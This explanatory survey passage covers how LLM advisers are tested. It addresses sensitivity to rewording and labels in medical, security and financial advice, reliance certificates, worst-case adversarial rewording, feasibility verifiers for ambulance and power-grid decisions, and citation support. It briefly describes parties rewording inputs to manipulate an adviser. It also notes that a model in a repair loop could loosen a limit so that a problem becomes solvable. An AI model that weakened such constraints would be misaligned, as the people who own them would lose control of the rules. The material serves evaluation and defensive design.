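Gourabathina and colleagues compared language models with physicians. Their benchmark contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 medical cases taken from Reddit posts, cancer summaries, clinical reasoning tests and dermatology questions. GPT-4o wrote versions that swapped or removed the patient's gender and, for the Reddit and cancer cases, versions with a more colourful or more uncertain tone. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the versions. The reference answer to each question was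 the majority answer of three physicians on the original case.

GPT-4o agreed with the reference in 91.7% of answers on the original cases, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. The colourful tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was among the least accurate on the original cases but lost at most 3.6 points under any change.

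Because a colourful rewrite might have altered the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

| | Needs a visit | Needs a test or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 |
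| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The comparison favors the physicians because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed. But that selection doesn't explain why two of the models lost 12 to 20 points on the same cases.

These figures don't need the subtraction for run-to-run disagreement. Random variation causes errors on both the original and the rewrite, so its effect largely cancels when the two accuracies are compared. Flips in opposite directions also cancel, so the figures give only a lower limit on the number of flips. If ten right answers became wrong and four wrong ones became right, accuracy on 100 cases would fall by six points although 14 recommendations had changed.

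Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. An adviser with this fault could fill a clinic with patients who don't need to be there. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about today's strongest models, but a hospital can run the same test on those.

### A misleading label on a bad plan

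Comparing a model with physicians still leaves open whether the physicians are right. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, chose a problem for which a program can calculate the best answer. A company has a limited budget for security measures, such as staff training or network monitoring. An attack graph maps the routes by which an intruder could reach a target such as a database, and each measure makes some steps on those routes harder. The risk of a plan s is the intruder's chance of success on the best remaining route:

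R(s) = max over routes of (the product of the success probabilities of the steps)

For example, if one route has two steps with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and another has a single step with a probability of 0.3, the routes succeed 20% and 30% of the time. The risk is the higher of the two, 30%, so spending more on the first route wouldn't reduce it. The best plan is the one with the lowest risk within the budget, but it is best only under the assumed probabilities, which nobody can measure exactly.

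The study used seven graphs based on real kinds of attack, with 27 combinations of graph and budget. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each proposed plans. The same four models then rated eight anonymous plans per combination, including the calculated optimum and a deliberately poor plan, from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). The optimum averaged 4.82 and the poor plan 1.76, so the models could generally tell them apart.

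When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor plan "optimal defender" and changed nothing else, its average score rose to 3.44. In 26% of ratings, it scored higher than the true optimum had when all the plans were anonymous. With a prompt that didn't mention risk reduction and asked for numerical scores, this happened in 71% of ratings. Calling the true optimum a poor strategy lowered its score by 0.44.

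The main prompt told the models to judge plans by the risk on the attack routes and gave them the graph and the ratings of the measures, so they had a better basis for judgement than the label. This is true even if the label counts as evidence because the person who wrote it may have done the calculation.

Replacing familiar names such as "MFA" (multi-factor authentication) with labels such as "control_1" had almost no effect on the ratings. The optimum scored 4.77 and the poor plan 1.82. The researchers then removed the graph as well, which made it impossible to tell which plan protected the routes best. The models still rated the plans, and gave the highest score, 5.42, to one that simply bought the measures with the highest effectiveness ratings.

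These tests concern models that rate plans, and an adviser that proposes plans might be less affected by labels. The results also do not separately report repeated ratings under identical labels, so some of the individual wins may be due to chance. The 1.68-point rise in the average, over 108 ratings, is harder to attribute to chance. An organisation that asks an adviser to compare suppliers' offers should remove phrases such as "recommended option" from the offers before the adviser reads them, and test whether restoring those phrases changes its choice.

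### When the client's own answer is unstable

Financial advisers ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. The answer is supposed to affect the advice, but people don't answer consistently. In a US survey that asked 3,712 households the same four-option question in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different option the second time.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how this affects recommendations. They described 800 of the households to seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They described each household once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same. The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed,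 it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so these advisers would have appeared quite steady in a repeatability test.

It isn't obvious whether such a change of input is decision-preserving. The advice should change if the client has become more cautious, but not if the client ticked the wrong box. One survey came before the 2008 financial crisis and the other after it, so some of the changes were probably real. However, the average swing was similar, at 11 to 18 points, in a separate test where people answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

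Statistics offers a compromise. The correlation between the two answers, 0.47, estimates how much of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people. Facts such as age and wealth already predict 0.21 of that variation. The weight that an adviser should then give to a change in the answer is

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This claim is less well supported than the measured swings, because it assumes that a model's advice when the prompt calls the answer "very reliable" shows how the model would treat a perfectly measured attitude. It also depends on how much of the change was noise. If the answers had a reliability of 0.8, the models would have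 moved their advice only 1.1 to 1.5 times as far as they should have.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested both kinds of change with 200 of the households. In one script, the client gave an answer one level away from the previous one and, if asked, said it was a mistake. In another, the client gave the same new answer but, if asked, confirmed that the change was deliberate. Models that advised without asking couldn't tell the scripts apart and moved the stock share by an average of 33.5 points in both.

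A warning in the prompt that such answers are unreliable reduced the movement after a mistake to 17.8 points. But it also roughly halved the response to a deliberate change, so the advice became steadier partly because it depended less on what the client said. In the main sample, the same warning raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk.

A single clarifying question worked much better. It reduced the movement in the advice after a mistake to 1.9 points, and the response to a deliberate change was 12% larger than before. Real clients will answer less clearly than the scripted replies, and an adviser also has to identify when to ask. A bank could still copy the test cheaply, since the main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98.

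### A certificate for a single recommendation

The tests so far describe an adviser's behaviour over many cases. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for a single recommendation, to be used when someone has to decide whether to rely on it. They use "warrant" to mean how widely a recommendation holds. It may hold only for some versions of the situation, for the whole situation described, or beyond it. Warrant can't be observed directly, so they estimate it by asking the model a series of related questions and call the result a "reliance certificate".

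Suppose the original question asks which of two training courses is better for managers. The table shows, for each of the test's four tiers, the category a recommendation gets if it first reverses at that tier.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question again | No Warrant |
| T1 | The form of the question | The courses in the other order | No Warrant |
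| T2 | The situation becomes narrower | Managers in human resources | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts | All employees | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. T0 tests whether the recommendation is repeatable, and T1 tests whether it survives input changes that should not alter the decision. A reversal at T2 or T3 need not be a fault, because a different course may then suit human resources managers better. Such a reversal shows which detail the person needs to settle before acting.

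In the main set-up, another language model writes the variations. The tested model answers the original question ten more times for T0, then answers about four variations for T1 and eight each for T2 and T3. A recommendation fails a tier if the model reverses it even once, so luck affects the result. A recommendation that the model gives in 90% of runs will fail T0 about two times in three.

Vardi and Sedoc checked the certificate in several ways:

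- Eighteen people classified 24 of the variations as narrower, broader and so on. The majority agreed with the intended tier for 23 of them. Individual ratings agreed less often for T1, at 78.5%, which is a concern because one mislabelled T1 question can produce a verdict of No Warrant.
- Subject experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions, ten for each category. For all six models tested, the average category never fell as the experts' category rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. Exact matches ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing would give about 25%.
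- Sixty-three people answered questions from a separate set of 100, with about 21 answers to each. Recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be on questions where people agreed more. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 across seven models, and six of them were significant.

The certificate also gives information that a model's stated confidence doesn't. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 mini both gave outputs with a stated confidence of 100% and then failed T0 and T1.

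A recommendation can have Strong Warrant and still be wrong. A model can repeat the same false answer through all four tiers, and Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything. The set of questions is also finite, and missing variations can only make the warrant look stronger than it is. Human agreement is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. Participants split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

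The evidence comes from everyday and business questions with two options, and the study didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see the certificate. A hospital could use the method to find out which detail of a case to check, if its clinicians write the narrower versions. The hospital would first have to run the certificate on cases with known answers, to see how often its model's bad advice gets Strong Warrant.

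### Natural variation and deliberate attacks

A low average flip rate under ordinary rewording is adequate evidence if nobody is trying to influence the adviser. Paramedics don't choose their words to be sent to a particular hospital, but people who claim on insurance, apply for loans or sell equipment to a hospital have a reason to search for the wording that gets the answer they want. Purushothama and colleagues tested 14 open models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance scenarios and found that slight changes in the form of the question could lead to very different conclusions. They warn that an interested party in a legal dispute could exploit this.

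Average sensitivity is the chance that a typical rewording flips a recommendation. Worst-case sensitivity is the share of cases in which at least one permitted rewording flips it, and this can be far higher. Suppose a rewording flips the recommendation 3% of the time on average. If every case has this same 3% chance, independently for each attempt, someone who tries 50 wordings will get a flip in 78% of cases. If instead the flips all occur in one case in ten, where each wording has a 30% chance, that person will get a flip in almost all of those cases and none of the others, which is about 10% of cases overall.

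To estimate the worst case, testers can have a person or program make a fixed number of attempts, such as 200, to change the advice on each case by rewording it, using the adviser's replies to guide later attempts. Experts should then confirm that each successful rewording kept the facts the same, since different facts could justify different advice. Testers should also rerun the successful wordings several times, because some changes in advice will come from random sampling. The report should give the share of cases in which the advice changed within 10, 50 and 200 attempts. These figures are lower limits on the worst case, since a more skilled attacker might change the advice in more cases.

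### What certification methods for text guarantee

A certification method tries to prove that no change within a defined set can flip a recommendation, so that testers don't have to rely on having searched for such a change and found none. One approach, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, blanks out random words in each and takes the majority of the adviser's answers.

Take a 100-word report and copies that each show ten random words. Someone who replaces one word can affect only the copies that show it, which are 10% of all possible copies. If "Central" wins 70% of them, it must still have at least 60% after the replacement. In general, if the report has n words, each copy shows k of them and the attacker replaces d, the share of copies affected is

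1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Replacing five words affects 42% of the copies, so "Central" would need about 92% of the votes to be safe. Replacing seven affects more than half, and then no majority is large enough.

This guarantee requires that the adviser see very little of each report. Even to protect against a single replaced word, each copy must hide more than half of the text, and few advisers could choose a hospital from ten words picked at random from a report. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the adviser's ordinary answers. The vote shares are estimates from a sample of the possible copies, so the proof holds only with a stated level of confidence.

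A more basic problem is that the method counts replaced words regardless of their meaning. If a certificate guarantees that replacing any one word can't change the recommendation, it also guarantees that the recommendation will stay the same when "no bleeding" becomes "severe bleeding", even though that change is relevant to the decision. The certificate also doesn't cover a complete paraphrase, which replaces far more than six words.

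Other certificates cover any combination of swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, which is closer to a set of decision-preserving changes. But they depend on the quality of the list, since "serious" and "critical" may be synonyms in a newspaper but separate categories in a hospital. They also don't cover new sentence structures or added remarks, and like the word-count method, they can hold for a wrong recommendation as well as a right one.

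A buyer who receives a claim of "certified robustness" should ask exactly which changes to the input it covers, and have experts check whether any of them should change the advice. Where people have a reason to manipulate the wording, restricting the input is often more practical. A dosing adviser that accepts only a few fixed fields leaves no wording to manipulate, although someone can still enter a false age.

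## Checking that a recommendation can be carried out

A recommendation is feasible only if it satisfies every hard constraint when someone carries it out. A constraint is hard if no other advantage of the action can make up for breaking it. Suppose the ambulance service has a patient with a suspected stroke, on a night when all three hospitals have a free bed. North is 8 minutes away but has no stroke unit. East has one, but the drive takes 34 minutes and the limit is 30. Central has a stroke unit and is 19 minutes away, so it is the only hospital that qualifies.

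### Four results that one pass rate can hide

When a supplier reports that 98% of an adviser's answers were "valid", the word can mean any of four things:

- The answer is well formed, so a program can read it. "North or Central" isn't, because the adviser must name one hospital.
- The answer refers to something that exists. "Central Children's" fails if the service has no hospital of that name on its list.
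- The action satisfies every constraint. For the stroke patient, North and East fail.
- The action is the best of the feasible options. Central wins automatically here. For a patient with a broken hip, North would also qualify, and would be the better choice if the service prefers the shorter drive.

Suppose the service tests 200 cases, each with at least one qualifying hospital, and gets these invented results.

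| Level | Answers that pass | Share of all 200 | Share of those that passed the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 196 | 98% | 98% |
| Names a real hospital | 193 | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Satisfies every constraint | 178 | 89% | 92% |
| Names the best qualifying hospital | 160 | 80% | 90% |

The adviser's feasibility rate is 89%. A supplier could report 92% by leaving out the seven malformed answers, which failed earlier. It could also count individual checks instead of whole recommendations. The other 193 answers each went through three checks, for the bed, the drive and the stroke unit, making 579 in total. If each of the 15 infeasible answers broke one rule, 564 checks passed, which is 97%. A requirement should count whole recommendations and treat malformed answers as failures.

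### Building the verifier

A verifier is a program or procedure, independent of the model, that accepts or rejects a recommendation. In the invented test, 11% of the answers, or 110 in every 1,000, were infeasible or unusable. If at most one such answer in every 1,000 the model gives may reach the dispatcher, the verifier can wrongly accept no more than one of those 110. The service can build and test the verifier in five steps.

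1. List the constraints and give each one an owner, who decides when it changes. The hospitals own the bed counts, for example, and the service's medical director owns the 30-minute limit. Unwritten rules are the easiest to lose. *TACIT* (2026), a paper on repairing optimisation models, notes that requirements missing from a problem description can't readily appear in a formulation built from it. *OptArgus* (2026) includes missing default business rules in its catalogue of modelling errors, so the owners should ask dispatchers which rules they follow without thinking.

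2. Encode the constraints that a program can check, with their units, their tolerances and what happens if data are missing. Grid-Mind, a system for assessing new connections to an electricity grid, is a good model. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, sets one voltage limit for normal operation (within 5% of the nominal value) and a looser one for after an equipment failure (within 10%). In normal operation, results very close to a limit count as borderline. If a request lacks a required input, the system asks for it instead of guessing. The ambulance verifier should likewise reject a hospital whose drive time is missing.

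3. Build the verifier separately from the model. It should read the bed register itself, because the model may have copied the bed count wrongly. Someone other than the author of the prompt should write it, since one person's misreading of a rule could otherwise end up in both.

4. Test the verifier on actions known to be good or bad. For each constraint, prepare one action that breaks only that constraint and one that just satisfies it, such as drives of 31 and 29 minutes. The data must make the constraint matter. *ORGEval* (2025) describes a car factory that can build 80 vehicles but sell only 40. A faulty model of the factory, with a mistaken extra constraint, gives the same production plan as the correct one on those figures. Similarly, a verifier without a bed rule would pass every test on a night when all the hospitals had beds. Count wrongly rejected good actions too, because a verifier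 that rejects everything catches every bad one.

5. Name the constraints left to human judgement. The crew may see ice on the road, or the patient may refuse a hospital. The dispatcher's screen should list what the verifier checked and what it didn't.

For some kinds of advice, a program can check very little. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast wind turbine output. A program could check only that each forecast had the right format and fell between 0 and 1,500 kW. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-hour forecasts were off by an average of 1,102 kW.

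### What happens on electricity grids

Electricity grids are a useful test of feasibility because many of their constraints are physical laws that a program can check. In the optimal power flow problem, an operator sets the generators to meet demand at the lowest cost. Each generator and voltage must stay within its limits, and the power arriving at every connection point, called a bus, must equal the power leaving it. A model can meet a generator's limit using one line of its input, but the balance at a bus depends on the rest of the network.

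*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on power grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. Most of the models passed 55% to 60% of the individual checks, whatever their size or training. On the two smaller grids, generator and voltage limits held at least 96% of the time, but power balanced at only 0.1% to 25% of buses. Balance checks made up about 40% of the total, so a model could score about 60% by keeping every number within its limits, without balancing power at any bus. The models' scores therefore show almost no ability to solve the problem.

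A feasible answer must balance every bus, so the share of feasible answers can't exceed the average share of balanced buses. At most 25% of answers were therefore feasible for the best combination of model and grid, and at most 0.13% for the worst. Training on solved examples made more answers well formed but hardly changed the constraint score, from which Bernier and colleagues excluded malformed answers. On the 118-bus grid, Llama 3.1 8B never produced an answer that a program could read, even after training.

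These were small models, but stronger ones also perform poorly without tools. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the easier task of calculating power flows for fixed generator settings. The average imbalance in its answers was 2 MW per bus on a 14-bus grid and 83 MW on a 118-bus grid. When the model could call a power-flow program, the imbalance almost disappeared because the program did the calculation.

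They also compared the two approaches on 20 days of electric-car charging at a site with a 50 kW limit. The tool in this comparison was a solver, a program that searches for the best option within stated constraints. The figures are averages.

| | Cost | Peak load | Energy not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | $95 | 77 kW | 209 kWh |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | $63 | 28 kW | 265 kWh |
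| Either model with a solver | $101 | 47 kW | 28 kWh |

Sonnet's own schedules cost the least because cars left without the energy their drivers had asked for. Quality should therefore be compared only among options that meet the constraints. The solver also left 28 kWh undelivered because the site's limit made full delivery impossible on busy days.

In another test, an agent based on GPT-4o tried to repair power grids in 39 scenarios, most of them faults. After each action, it ran a simulation and tried again if problems remained. The agent removed every violation in 17 scenarios, compared with 3 for a model that could propose only one action and had no simulation. On the 14-bus grid, the agent's "feasibility" was 100%, but it removed every violation in only 8 of 13 scenarios. "Feasible" here meant only that the power-flow calculation had reached a solution, so the grid could still have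 overloaded lines. A buyer should therefore ask which checks a feasibility figure is based on.

Training can help when the action is simple. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained GPT-4.1 mini to recommend which power lines to open after a utility has shut off others to prevent wildfires. The model could recommend opening at most three lines and had to write its plan in a fixed format. The full power-flow calculation failed for half of its plans before training and for fewer than 10% afterwards. The calculation failed even less often for plans from a small conventional neural network, so this result isn't a reason to prefer a language model.

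In *PowerAtlas*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set models the much larger task of scheduling five generators over 24 hours and placing 37 computing jobs in four data centres. They trained three small models with feedback from a scoring program. The table shows how much the average violation fell and how many of 40 schedules were usable.

| Trained model | Fall in average violation | Well formed | Passed all hourly checks |
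|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Falcon3-3B | 98% | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The decreases in the first column are based on 10, 12 and 40 cases. The models' mistakes became much smaller, but every schedule still contained some. A conventional solver produced a schedule that passed the same checks in all 40 cases, taking at most 20 seconds for each. The trained models took 19 to 57 seconds on average, although on different hardware.

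The hourly checks didn't cover the rules on how quickly a generator can change its output or how long it must stay on or off. When Jiang and colleagues checked these rules separately, all 54 well-formed schedules broke at least one of them.

### What to do with an infeasible recommendation

Suppose the adviser recommends East for the stroke patient. There are four common ways to handle this.

| Design | What happens |
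|---|---|
| Reject and fall back | The screen shows the hospital in the district plan |
| Return the error and retry | The model receives "East: 34 minutes, limit 30" and answers again |
| Let a solver repair the action | A program replaces East with the nearest qualifying hospital |
| Let the model only translate | The model fills in the patient's details and a program chooses the hospital, so the model never recommends East |

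Rejecting the answer is the simplest and fastest design, but how well it works depends on the fallback. Chehade and Zhu's system does nothing if no plan passes its checks, which is sensible only if the grid is already safe. The ambulance service's plan may name a hospital that is full, so the dispatcher phones first. If 11% of answers are rejected, the service would use the fallback for about 1,100 of its 10,000 calls a year. If that is too often, the service needs a better adviser or another design.

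Retrying seems to solve this cheaply. If each try has an 80% chance of being feasible and the tries are independent, three tries succeed 99.2% of the time:

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

But the tries are rarely independent, because the same model reads the same case each time. Suppose the adviser always succeeds on 75% of cases and has only a 20% chance per try on the rest. Its success rate on a single try is still 80%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is only 87%. The telephone triage study by Janiszewski and colleagues shows how large this effect can be, although it measured accuracy and not feasibility. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 66%, so if tries were independent, it would have a 96% chance of at least one right answer in three. But the model got 12 of the 50 scenarios wrong every time, so even ten tries could have produced a right answer in only 76% of scenarios.

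Returning the error message to the model should help, since the message describes what was wrong, but the service has to measure how much. Each retry also takes time before the deadline and adds another chance that the verifier will accept a bad proposal. If every proposal for a case is bad and the verifier misses 5% of bad proposals, the chance that one gets through is 5% after one try and 14% after three. The service should set the number of retries in advance and include them when it tests the verifier.

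Chehade and Zhu use a variant that generates several plans in parallel, discards those that fail its checks and picks the best of the rest. This saves time, but the plans can still share an error.

If a solver repairs the action, the result satisfies every encoded constraint whenever that is possible. Repair can also be quick. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, a simple rule placed the computing jobs and a solver then set the generators. Within a 20-second limit, this method passed the hourly checks in 39 of 40 cases and took a median of 1.5 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when the solver did everything. They didn't try it with a language model's placements. But a repair can discard the model's reason for its choice. If the crew had mentioned that East holds the patient's records, the program would replace East without taking that into account. The model's explanation would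 then describe a hospital that the patient isn't going to, so the screen should show that the program made the choice and why.

For decisions with written rules, such as the choice of hospital, the best design is usually to have the model only translate the problem for a solver. In the car-charging study, both models passed the problem to the solver correctly on all 20 days. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn written descriptions into scheduling problems for power stations, and reports success on all of its own test scenarios.

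The system returns errors to the model for up to five rounds of repair, in which the model may change the constraints as well as the data. This is risky because, if no hospital is within 30 minutes, the easiest way to make the problem solvable is to raise the limit to 35. The model should be able to correct a misread address, but only the medical director should be able to change the limit.

### A correct solution to the wrong problem

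A solver's answer satisfies every constraint it was given, but the solver reports no error if the language model left out a constraint when translating the case into a problem to solve. For example, if the model overlooks a suspected stroke, the solver correctly applies the remaining constraints and chooses North, the nearest hospital with a bed, even though nobody there can treat a stroke.

Silent errors, in which the code runs but describes the wrong problem, can be very common. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that combine several parts. Of the programs it wrote, 91.1% gave the solver a feasible problem, but only 0.5% described the right one. The survey also reports that returning the solver's error messages addresses only 21% to 31% of failures, because in the rest the code runs normally. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) likewise criticizes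 existing methods for starting to debug only when the code raises an error. It found that missing constraints made up 37% of the errors on one set of problems and 20% on another.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were wrongly specified constraints, the largest category. In *OR-License* (2026), which tests models on whole optimisation projects, 43% of Claude Opus 5's errors concerned static constraints. Coding and delivery problems were the largest category for only two of the eleven models. These results suggest that a reviewer with limited time should check the constraints before the code, though the percentages are shares of errors and don't show how often the models fail.

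Testers can find some missing constraints by changing a limit and checking whether the answer changes. If they set Central's free beds to zero and the program still chooses Central, the bed rule is missing. The survey describes ReLoop, a method that automates this idea and raised the share of correct formulations for a Claude Opus model from 22.6% to 31.1%. The gain is modest, partly because testers can only vary the constraints they have listed.

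An independent verifier gives more protection if it works from the original rules and data rather than the model's translation. Even then, it needs the information that the patient may be having a stroke. If it relies on the form, where the model entered "suspected stroke: no", it will approve North too. The screen should therefore show the dispatcher that entry next to the crew's own words. For recurring decisions, experts can write the constraints once, so that the model fills in only the details of each case. The model can still choose the wrong program. In Shamseldein's tests, DeepSeek-V3 extracted the details of every request correctly but picked the right tool in only 84% of 50 scenarios.

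### When the check goes out of date

A recommendation can pass every check and become infeasible before anyone acts on it. Suppose Central has one free bed, and other patients take its beds at an average rate of one every two hours. If arrivals are random, the chance that someone has taken the bed after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/120)

This gives 0.8% after one minute and 12% after 15 minutes. The service allows only one infeasible recommendation in 1,000. Recommendations of a last bed would exceed that rate about seven seconds after the check, which is less time than a dispatcher needs to read the screen.

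Checking more often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone can take the bed just after the last check. Instead, when the dispatcher accepts Central, the hospital's system should confirm that the bed is free and reserve it in the same step. If the system can't do this, the service should withdraw the recommendation. Without a reservation, the chance of losing the bed during the 19-minute drive would be 15%.

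A clear road can't be guaranteed, so the drive time needs a safety margin. If the limit is 30 minutes and the estimates are sometimes four minutes too low, the verifier should accept only hospitals with an estimated drive time of 26 minutes or less. This will sometimes rule out a hospital that the ambulance could have reached in time, and the medical director has to decide whether the added safety justifies that. The system can also repeat the check during the drive and alert the dispatcher if a road closes.

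A test on frozen data can't detect when a check has gone out of date. The testers should replay last year's calls with the bed register changing as it did at the time, and include a realistic delay while the dispatcher reads the screen. They should then judge each recommendation by the register as it stood when the dispatcher accepted it.

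## Checking the grounds of a recommendation and keeping a record

A recommendation can satisfy every hard constraint and still rest on a mistake. For example, an adviser may misread a blood result and recommend a full dose that is in stock and below the legal maximum. Before she acts, the doctor needs to check the grounds for the advice, meaning the sources, data, calculations and rules behind it. Months later, an investigator may need to establish what the adviser told her and what information it used.

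An adviser can let a doctor check a recommendation without leaving a record for an investigator, and vice versa. A screen that links each claim to its source helps the doctor, but the investigator can't use it if the hospital didn't store it. If the adviser gives only the instruction "give 500 mg", the investigator can see what happened from a complete log, but the doctor has nothing to check.

### Four checks on one dose

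Suppose the dosing adviser recommends a full dose for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. It explains that the hospital's guideline calls for a reduced dose if creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 40 ml per minute. Her blood creatinine is 1.2 mg/dl, so her clearance is 42. A standard formula for women is

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The hospital can check this explanation in four steps.

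1. Source: a program confirms that the guideline exists, that it is the current edition and that the quoted passage appears in it word for word. A pharmacist confirms that the passage covers this drug and this kind of patient.

2. Data: a program reads the latest creatinine result from the laboratory system and compares the value, the unit and the time. Here the adviser used the right value.

3. Calculation: a program recomputes the clearance outside the model and gets 35, not 42. The model left out the factor of 0.85. Yesterday's creatinine of 1.0 would have produced almost the same wrong figure with the correct formula, so the data need their own check.

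4. Rules: a program applies "reduce the dose below 40" to the recomputed 35 and rejects the full dose. This is a formal check, because someone has written the rule in a form that a program can evaluate. A pharmacist has to apply a rule such as "consider a lower dose in frail patients" by hand.

The order matters. If the rule check had used the adviser's own figure of 42, it would have approved the full dose.

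A second language model that reads the rules and gives a verdict is not a formal check. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study of financial agents, compared ways of deciding whether a banking agent may carry out an action. The agent completed more of the main tasks with structural checks alone than with either set-up that added a model as gatekeeper. This comparison is only descriptive, because 47 of the 1,080 runs had no known outcome. In separate tests, the models' repeated permission decisions sometimes contradicted the rules written for the test.

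A formal check also depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test in which Zhang and other weather researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer eight questions about journal articles. Its accuracy was between 86% and 98%. If a rule needed all eight answers and the errors were independent, all eight would be correct between 30% and 85% of the time, even if the program applied the rule perfectly.

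### How often a citation supports the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. Most of the measurements concern the second question.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements occurred independently, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.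 More than half of the answers were fully supported, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. A reviewer who finds one unsupported statement should therefore check the rest of that answer closely.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. Another language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and supported the claim. The table includes the models with the highest and lowest scores for factual support.

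| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A doctor who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about the claim. More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The quality of the links and their relevance to the topic stayed almost as high.

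The scoring was strict. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a fact counted as unsupported if the judge's verdict was uncertain. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Other tests give much better results. In one cited by *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Published error rates vary too much for a hospital to adopt one as its own. Its adviser would also probably cite a closed library of guidelines, a setup that Onweller and colleagues didn't test.

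Some claims fail a citation check only because the citation is misplaced. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the largest share of supported claims, 30% to 46%, had support in the citation attached to them, but that a substantial share had support in another source cited in the same answer. Testers should count claims with misplaced citations separately, because the adviser needs to move the citation rather than withdraw the claim.

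To test its own adviser, the hospital can draw one claim at random from each of 300 answers and have two pharmacists compare it with the cited passage. If the passages support all 300 claims, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the adviser's claims are unsupported. The pharmacists should judge specific claims rather than give their general impression of an answer. Nias and colleagues asked people to rate how openly 240 model answers showed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The average rating was 2.43 out of 5, but agreement between raters was only 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

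### Why written reasoning is not proof

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the recommendation. A model generates its explanation token by token, like the rest of its answer, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation describes the computation that produced the recommendation.

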